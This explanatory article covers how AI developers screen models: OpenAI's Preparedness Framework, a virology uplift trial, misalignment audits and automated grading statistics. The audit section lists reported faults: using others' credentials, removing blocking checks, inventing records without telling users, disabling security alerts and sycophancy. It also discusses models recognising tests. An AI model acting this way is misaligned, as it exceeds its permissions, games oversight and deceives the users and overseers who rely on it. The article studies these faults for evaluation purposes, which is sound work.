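OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a process of automated tests followed by expert red-teaming and trials for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* if it brings a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs them during development.

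The first stage consists of *scalable evaluations*, automated tests of proxies for these abilities. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The second stage consists of *deep dives*, which can include red-teaming (experts attack the model or try to get harmful help from it), tests by outside organisations and laboratory studies. OpenAI built the automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which did not involve a major new training run.

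OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model the framework covers and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders. The committee can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence. If the scores are all below their indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action. No score triggers a deep dive automatically, so the committee chooses whether to request one even when a model seems close to Critical. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

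This discretion has an advantage over a fixed rule, since the committee can order an in-depth evaluation of a low-scoring model if it distrusts the tests. But it can also skip the evaluation when a launch date is close, and an outsider who knew all the scores couldn't predict whether the committee would order one.

OpenAI also screens models before the first tests. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if their abilities have increased unexpectedly. OpenAI therefore has to notice the increase before it runs the tests designed to measure it. Ordinary performance tests would probably reveal a large jump, but might miss one confined to a narrow and dangerous skill.

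OpenAI also promises periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. These could expose hazards that the tests missed if some examined models that scored below the thresholds, but the framework doesn't require this.

Smaller developers can use a similar design. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with low-cost tests.

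### Where to set the alarm

A given correlation between a cheap test and the full evaluation is much less useful in safety screening than in plant breeding, because a developer needs to find every dangerous model. A breeder can lose a few of the best varieties in screening and still find a very good one among the rest.

Suppose the most harmful 10% of a developer's many models are dangerous enough to need an expert's attention. The table shows how many of these the test would flag, assuming, as Cochran did, that scores follow a bell curve.

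| Share of all models flagged | Dangerous models caught, screen correlation 0.5 | Dangerous models caught, screen correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 56% |
| 30% | 65% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% | 98% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a developer who flags only the top 10% of models misses about two thirds of the dangerous ones. Flagging half of all models still misses about one in six dangerous ones and saves only half of the experts' work. Cochran's best plan kept a sixth of the varieties after the first year, but flagging only a sixth of models would be far too strict here.

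Real models' abilities tend to rise with each release, so the models aren't a random sample from a fixed population. A threshold that flagged few models two years ago may flag all of them today. The test then no longer shows which models need study.

Automated tests can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI tries to prevent this by testing a version that almost never refuses, with its most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

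OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. A model that can't answer basic questions about a technique is unlikely to be a good tutor in it, but a model that answers them all isn't necessarily a good tutor. Such a test works as a first stage only if nearly every dangerous model would pass it.

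When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It did so with Astra in August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, left it unable to rule out Critical cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, after more tests, that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

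The first alarm was correct, but responding to it held up a lot of work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, delayed its largest planned training run and stopped many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity until they met a tougher standard. Some of this was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. A false alarm would have caused much the same delay, and a lenient threshold makes false alarms more likely.

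OpenAI is rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In late July, OpenAI disbanded the team that had assessed the most severe risks and gave its biological and cyber work to other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026).

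In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Some of the checks now done at the end of training would then happen partway through. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for this but had apparently not published one by early December, so the April 2025 version remained its latest Preparedness Framework.

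### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology is one of the few fields where a cheap safety test can be compared with a costly one. The cheap test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an AI model called Beam, used only the 107 questions that don't require images. Expert virologists scored 21.1% on these, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models. The report cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

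*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on several tests of this kind, and examines whether they also help beginners in a real laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, both groups worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

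| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and people who keep attending may differ from those who leave. But the group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

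After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from slightly harmful to quite helpful. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

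The trial was too small for its main result to show that the virology test raises false alarms. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. At the completion rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size would nearly double the number of beginners who can do this work, which would matter a great deal.

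Even a much larger trial of the same design couldn't have shown how well the virology test predicts real help. That would require comparing models with different scores, but the trial compared using high-scoring models with using none. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on that test and similar ones, and participants could switch between them freely.

A better check would give one group a high-scoring model and another a low-scoring one. Even if the groups' results were as far apart as 6.6% and 12%, each group would need well over 300 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The actual trial, with about 76 people in each group, already took some 22,600 hours of participants' time.

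Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why high test scores may not turn into laboratory success. First, experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Second, some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. If either is the main reason, the virology test overestimates the danger from beginners, and adding more questions of the same type wouldn't correct the overestimate.

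The other reason is that the participants may not have used the models well. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. If they did use the models poorly, the trial understates what a more practised user could achieve. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation. Hong and colleagues think both reasons may apply but couldn't separate them.

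OpenAI's definition of High concerns how much a model helps novices beyond older tools, and the trial comes much closer to measuring this than any question test does. Two of the models in the trial, o3 and o4-mini, were the first OpenAI released under the 2025 framework. Before their release, its committee had judged them below High in all three categories. The trial's results are consistent with that judgement but too uncertain to confirm it.

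The results were also out of date almost immediately. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. Two newer models came out during the eight-week trial, and participants started using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Breeders can wait years for a progeny trial because a bull's genes don't change in the meantime, but a developer that waited for a trial like this would have several newer models by the time it ended and the results were published.

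### Searching for misbehaviour

A model can also cause harm when nobody asks it to, for instance by exceeding its permissions or concealing a failure. Developers call this *misalignment*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to look for it: fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and automated audits.

OpenAI often creates a fixed test after discovering a fault. For GPT-6.2, these tests covered bypassing restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, taking destructive actions, following unauthorised requests from other AI agents and breaking the Model Spec. OpenAI gives every model the same tasks, so it can see whether a fault has become more or less common. The results can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. However, a model that passes every fixed test can still have a new fault.

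Automated audits look for new faults. OpenAI gives an AI *auditor agent* large amounts of computing power to explore how another model might misbehave. The auditor changes the task or its setting, observes the model's response and uses what it has learned to plan the next attempt. Human red-teamers work similarly, but software can make far more attempts.

The table lists some faults that OpenAI has disclosed, including the sycophancy of 2025.

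| Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Using other people's credentials to complete a task | Automated audit |
| Removing checks that blocked the model's progress | Automated audit |
| Inventing replacement records without telling the user | Automated audit |
| Disabling security alerts after misreading an instruction not to send messages | Use within the company |
| Flattering users and encouraging their impulses | Vague doubts from testers, then use by the public |

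The audits find serious faults, but the table can't show which method is best. OpenAI didn't report whether its fixed tests had missed each of these faults, or whether an audit would have found the last two. To compare the methods, a developer would have to run all of them on the same model.

The two faults in the bottom rows are hard to find by searching, perhaps because in both cases the model's behavior looked like what a user wanted. An auditor looking for forbidden actions might easily overlook a compliment, or an agent that seems to be following an instruction.

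When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a new fixed test for it. A costly audit thus leads to a cheap test, whereas in staged screening the cheap tests usually come first. OpenAI's test for unauthorised attacks likewise followed the Hugging Face break-in. Dairy breeders similarly added fertility to their index after fertility had already declined.

Audits matter most for rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. If the developer checks 10,000 ordinary conversations, there is a 90% chance that none will show the fault. But if 500 million people, as many as used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, have one conversation a week each, the fault will occur about 5,000 times a week. An auditor that deliberately creates the conditions for the fault is much more likely to find it before release.

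An audit doesn't show how often a fault would occur in practice, because the auditor may have needed thousands of attempts and a very unusual situation to produce it. Monitoring real use gives a better idea of the frequency, but it has its own selective labels problem. If a safeguard blocks an agent's action, OpenAI learns less about what the agent would have done next. The monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers give its models different work than most customers do.

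### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also estimate how often a fault will occur by making their tests more like real use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that prompts written for a test can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as a test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative. Researchers take past conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying information and have the new model write the next answer. They then count how often it misbehaves, tracking 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. When the new model acts as an agent, a second language model imitates the software tools' responses, because the new model may take steps that did not occur in the original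 session.

The researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release. They focused on behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because a forecast is most useful when something changes. The simulation's estimate was closer to the true rate than the rate from previous real use in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than an estimate from deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where they could compare the two. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of such changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts.

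These results are encouraging, but they rest on very small sets of 11 and four cases. Chance alone would produce at least 8 wins in 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. The study also covers only one company's models, and the method suits a developer that already has many users. Sheahan and Carroll worked with public conversations partly to try to give outside researchers something similar.

Difficult prompts are still useful for showing whether a model can fail under pressure. Tests designed for this produce a higher failure rate than ordinary use does, so developers would be wrong to treat that rate as a forecast of how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

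### When a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The simulation study measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to being tested or to what a test might require. It did so in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests but in only 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was much closer to the rate in real ones.

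In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned in this way respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being checked. But models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them.

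Whether this error matters depends on how the developer uses the score. Suppose three models ignore a warning in 12%, 8% and 4% of test cases, but in only 6%, 4% and 2% of real cases. The test ranks them correctly, so a developer can use it to choose the most careful model. But if the developer rejects every model with a failure rate above 5%, the test eliminates two of the three, although only one fails that often in real use. If the test understated failure rates instead, the same cutoff would let unsafe models through. Safety rules usually rely on cutoffs, so they need tests that measure failure rates accurately as well as rank models correctly.

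A developer can't easily correct for this with a single measure of how well a model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six such measures in openly available models and found that their results were barely correlated. It also found that recognising a test had a measurable effect on safety results, and it recommends reporting which kind of awareness a test measured.

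Evaluation awareness can also undermine the costly human stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The refusal was reasonable, but the developer still had to decide about the model, with one less source of evidence.

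If a model performs differently on tests of dangerous abilities than under real conditions, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a better way of measuring those abilities or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate. This suits a screen for danger, because an unreliable low score is not taken as evidence of safety. The approach is harder to apply to misalignment, because the most cautious assumption about an untested model would probably stop every release.

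The problem also returns with each generation of models. OpenAI says a test environment that seemed realistic to one model may be obviously artificial to the next, whether it is a simulation or a fixed test. Developers therefore have to keep checking whether test results match behaviour in real use, and they can complete that check only after people have started using the model.

Outside assessors will soon examine some of these tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four organisations access to internal models and records. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Apollo Research will assess whether the company's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.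 The assessors can see unreleased checkpoints and training data and talk to the people who did the work, so they may find faults that an outsider testing the finished model would miss. However, OpenAI chose the assessors and controls their access, and they have not yet published their reports.

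## Combining automated and expert grades of professional work

In most of the cases so far, an automated score alone determined which candidates people would evaluate. A developer can instead have an automated grader mark everything, have experts mark a sample, and combine the two sets of grades. The saving depends on how closely the automated grades follow the experts'. OpenAI measured this in 2025 on work from 44 occupations.

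*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark OpenAI used. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on the kind of work they do. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's.

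An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at median wages. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, though later comparisons on the same task were probably faster.

### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI also built a much cheaper grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure its agreement with experts, the company counted a verdict for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a verdict for the professional as 0, then subtracted the difference between two verdicts from 1. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

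A grader that rated every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader scores 16 points above that level and the experts 21, so the five-point gap between them is larger than it looks. Agreement is also easier to reach when the model is weak. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader could probably agree with them most of the time by always choosing the professional's work. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, but developers need the grader most for the strong ones.

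The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models rate their own answers more highly. This bias could determine the result of a comparison between OpenAI's model and a competitor's, but it may matter less when comparing checkpoints of one model, if it affects them all about equally.

OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. The grader has no internet access, so it can't grade tasks that need it, such as finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks in other languages. It also lacks some fonts, so a document may render differently than it would for a client, and it struggles with sounds other than speech. A developer who screened with this grader would learn little about a candidate's work with sound, and might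 reject a document for a layout fault that no client would see. OpenAI still recommends expert comparison and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for it.

### Results from 2026

Automated graders now rank many models on these tasks without experts. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three means little. An earlier version of the benchmark used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Such a ranking reflects the judge's preferences, which may differ from those of experts. *BRIDGE* (2026) also used Gemini 3 Pro to grade GDPval work, but without showing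 it the professional's version, and calls the result at best a proxy for expert preferences.

Graders agree with experts far more often when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, grades each piece of work on separate pass-or-fail criteria. By GDPval's measure of agreement, its automated grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of verdicts and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%, so the grader disagreed with an expert 19 times as often as another expert did. If its errors were independent, it would get at least one verdict wrong on 54% of pieces with 20 criteria. Some of its errors were false rejections, in which it failed work that meant the same as the expected answer but was worded differently, or judged an interactive product by reading its code without running it.

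In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, experts often disagreed about single statements, but an automated grader's scores still tracked their average (rank correlation 0.72 on 59 statements). In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated and human scores on business cases had a rank correlation of 0.54, close to the agreement among the human graders, though the automated judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient than they were.

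### Correcting automated grades with a sample

A developer can correct for a lenient or harsh grader by having experts grade a random sample of the same work. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). In its simplest form, the estimate of the average expert grade is

estimate = A + (E − a)

A is the average automated grade on a large amount of work. On the small sample that has both expert and automated grades, E is the average expert grade and a is the average automated grade.

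Suppose a model grades 2,000 student projects and gives them an average of 38 points. Teachers then grade a random sample of 50 and give an average of 78, while the model's average for those 50 is 37. The model is therefore about 41 points too harsh, and adding this difference to its average for all 2,000 projects gives an estimate of 38 + (78 − 37), or 79. This is one point above the teachers' average because the 50 projects were slightly worse than the rest, judging by the model's grades.

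A refined version multiplies both automated averages by a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the automated grades are uninformative, λ is zero and only the expert average remains. With the best weight and a very large number of automated grades, n expert grades are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades used alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this *effective sample size* as the number of expert grades that would give an equally narrow confidence interval. Here ρ is the correlation between automated and expert grades across pieces of work, usually all by the same candidate.

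| Correlation | Gain in effective sample size | What 50 expert grades are worth | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 55 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 67 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 98 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 263 | 81% |

These are best-case gains. With only ten automated grades for every expert grade, the gain at a correlation of 0.9 falls from 5.3 to 3.8.

By this formula, OpenAI's GDPval grader would save few expert grades. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, its 65.7% agreement with experts would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31, which saves roughly 10% of the grades. Using a second expert's grades instead, with 70.8% agreement, would save only about 17%. No cheap grade can predict one expert's verdict well, because professionals so often disagree about single comparisons.

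An automated grader's average error matters much less than its correlation with expert grades. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven automated graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, marked out of 100. The last column below gives the formula's result for four of the graders.

| Grader | Average difference from the assistants | Correlation | Best-case gain |
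|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 points | 0.74 | 2.2 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 points | 0.69 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 points | 0.61 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 points | 0.46 | 1.3 times |

Opus 5.5 is much more useful once a sample of human grades corrects the average. Without that correction, Opus would probably reject many projects that the assistants would pass if the pass mark were fixed, so Haiku 4.5 might look like the better screen. Some of the harshness may come from the set-up, because the automated graders used a slightly different marking scheme and had no record of the code being run.

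The correction can also make the estimate less accurate when the expert sample is very small, because the developer has to estimate λ from that sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the method improves on expert grades alone only if the correlation between automated and expert grades is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert grades. This threshold is 0.35 with ten expert grades and 0.1 with 102.

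### Choosing between candidates

A developer usually wants to know which candidate is better, so the difference between two averages matters more than either average. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the correction to pairs of translation systems in six WMT datasets. Both systems translate the same sentences, and the method uses the difference between their scores on each sentence. The share of human grades saved is about the square of the correlation between the differences in metric scores and the differences in human grades. A metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can therefore still help, because comparing its scores with the human grades shows that the differences need reversing.

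Combining automated and expert grades is an alternative to rejecting candidates by their automated scores. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates and can pay for 2,000 expert grades. Keeping only ten finalists allows 200 expert grades each, while keeping all 100 candidates allows 20 each. If automated and expert grades have a correlation of 0.5, combining them can make those 20 expert grades as precise as up to 27 would be alone. If single expert grades have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error is then about 5 points for each of the 100 candidates, compared with 1.8 for each finalist.

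No candidate is rejected without expert grades, but the estimates are too rough to separate candidates a few points apart. The developer could use half of the grades on all the candidates and the rest on the leaders, much as the WMT organisers plan to do with their human judgements.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers testing models that may be better than any available judge have the most to gain from this method. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a model is better than its judge, correction can save at most half of the expert grades.

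The proof covers evaluations where each answer is either right or wrong. It assumes that experts grade a random sample of the answers, and that the correction uses only the experts' and the automated judge's verdicts, not the content of the answers. It also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Under these conditions ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so no unbiased method can more than double the effective sample size, however many automated verdicts the developer collects.

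A good model makes few mistakes, and the automated judge makes at least as many. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The judge then gets 100 verdicts wrong, and the gain from combining its grades with expert grades depends on which 100 they are.

| The judge's 100 errors | Squared correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 100 correct answers, catches every mistake | 0.44 | 1.8 times |
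| Rejects 50 correct answers, misses 50 mistakes | 0.20 | 1.25 times |
| Approves everything, so misses all 100 mistakes | 0 | None |

Even in the first row, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. The other rows show that high agreement alone is weak evidence of a judge's usefulness, since all three judges agree with the truth equally often.

A weak judge can reverse a ranking if its grades are used without correction. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong. The best candidate has the most of them, so it gets the lowest score and a hard cut would reject it first. Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version with real models. The order of the ten best models changed greatly when Llama 3 70B supplied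 the answer key for a knowledge test.

In the experiments, the gain usually stayed below two, even when the judge was the stronger model, and was often much smaller. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities helped somewhat but didn't remove the limit for models better than the judge.

The correction can gain more when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is four times instead of two. A computer that checks a proof, or a grader that has the correct answer, may therefore save much more, but graders of prose have no such answer key.

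Later work mostly changes the theorem's assumptions and doesn't refute it. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several automated graders. A panel of graders could exceed the limit if its combined verdict is more accurate than the model being tested, but adding graders that make the same mistakes would help little. Other methods choose which answers experts grade, such as those on which the automated grader is least certain. The proof doesn't cover these methods because it assumes answers are sampled uniformly. Dorner and colleagues tried a related approach, sampling separately within groups of similar questions, but rarely gained more than a factor of two for the best models.

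*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) build on the judge's two error rates instead. A standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the judge wrongly passes 0.2 of bad answers. If it passes 70% of all answers, the true share of good answers is (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 71%. A developer could reuse the two rates for a candidate with a different share of good answers, as long as the judge is equally reliable on both candidates. Li's comparison of code judges suggests that reliability may differ between candidates, since the judges accepted failing patches more often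 from capable agents.

Correcting an automated judge without any expert grades is riskier. Many judges rate long answers higher, and one correction is to subtract the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped when length was irrelevant to quality but hurt when the reference rankings also favored detail. In one test with seven answers per question, the share of the two best answers recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Without trusted grades, a developer can't tell whether the correction will help or hurt.

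### Letting the judge decline

A developer can also accept an automated judge's verdict only when the judge's confidence is high and send the remaining cases to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts match the human majority at a chosen rate, such as 85%. They started with a very strict threshold and, using up to 500 comparisons that people had already judged, lowered it step by step until an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate reached 15%. With their settings, a threshold chosen this way meets the target at least 90% of the time.

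The method depends on a realistic measure of confidence, and judge models tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues therefore gave the model a few preferences from each of several real annotators, had it judge once in the style of each, and averaged the results, so that disagreement among the simulated annotators lowers the confidence. For GPT-4, this halved the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement.

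They also tried starting with cheap judges. Mistral 7B or GPT-3.5 gave a verdict if its confidence was high enough and otherwise passed the case to a stronger model. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the case got no verdict. The table shows results on chatbot conversations, with costs relative to the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair once.

| Method | Target | Agreement with people | Pairs judged | Cost |
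|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | None | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Three judges, one simulated annotator | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Three judges, one simulated annotator | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Three judges, five simulated annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

These savings are in computing costs, not expert time. Suppose a developer has 5,000 pairs and wants people to judge the ones the models decline. At the 85% target, people would judge 500 pairs to set the threshold and about 1,660 declined pairs, which is 57% less work than judging all 5,000. The declined pairs are also harder. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those pairs and 90% on the others, so the declined pairs may each need several experts.

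The guarantee applies to all accepted verdicts together, so the judge could be right 95% of the time about one candidate and 75% about another and still meet an 85% target, even though the comparison between them would be unfair. The method did meet its targets when the threshold was set on one group of models and tested on others, which is encouraging for new candidates. Dorner and colleagues warn that declining can bias an evaluation if the judge declines more often for better or worse models. Having people judge the declined cases removes that bias but leaves the errors in the verdicts the judge was confident about. People would have to check a random sample of those verdicts to find out how common the errors are for each candidate.

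### Checking a random sample of rejects

A developer who uses a strict cutoff can still have experts check a random sample of rejects. If a share p of the rejects is good, the chance that a sample of n contains no good ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the experts find none, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share of good rejects that the sample could plausibly have missed.

| Rejects checked, none good | Share of all rejects that may still be good (95% confidence) |
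|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Jung and colleagues use the same kind of limit to set their thresholds. If two of the 30 rejects turn out to be good, the limit rises from 9.5% to 19.5%.

In the example of 100 models, checking 30 of the 90 rejects would quadruple the experts' work. Even if the experts found no good models among those 30, up to seven of the other 60 could be good. Auditing the rejects makes more sense when the candidates are single pieces of work, such as 10,000 rejected drafts, or when the developer will use the same screen for several releases and can spread the checks over them.

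Rejects that scored just below the cut-off are more likely to be good than other rejects, so a developer may want experts to check a larger share of these near misses. The sample can still give an unbiased estimate of how many rejects are good if every reject has a known chance of selection and the developer weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If the experts check half of the near misses and a tenth of the rest, each good near miss counts as two and each other good reject as ten. Checking only near misses would require fewer expert evaluations, but it would never find a good candidate that scored very badly because the test didn't measure its main strength.

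An audit of rejected candidates recovers only the good ones in the sample. It is mainly useful for showing whether the cutoff is too strict or the test needs changing, for instance if the good rejects have something in common.

### Traits nobody asked the experts to grade

All three methods treat the expert's grade as the truth, so they can't recover a trait that the grade leaves out. GDPval's experts chose the better of two pieces of work. Each choice combined accuracy, appearance and everything else into one verdict, as a selection index does, but each expert decided the weights. Experts praised Claude Opus 4.1 especially for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy, a difference that the models' win rates alone wouldn't reveal.

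The win rate also counts every loss equally. OpenAI later had other experts rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. They most often rated the model's work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Two models with the same win rate could differ greatly in how often they fail this badly. Collecting more verdicts on which piece is better would make the win rate more precise but would not show this difference.

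Experts can still report problems that nobody listed if they can explain their verdicts. GDPval's graders wrote detailed reasons, which OpenAI sorted into groups. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5 to check its documents as images before submitting them. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often.

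Written reasons can't cover situations that the tasks don't include. GDPval normally gives the model all the context it needs, but workers often have to find out what a client wants. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.
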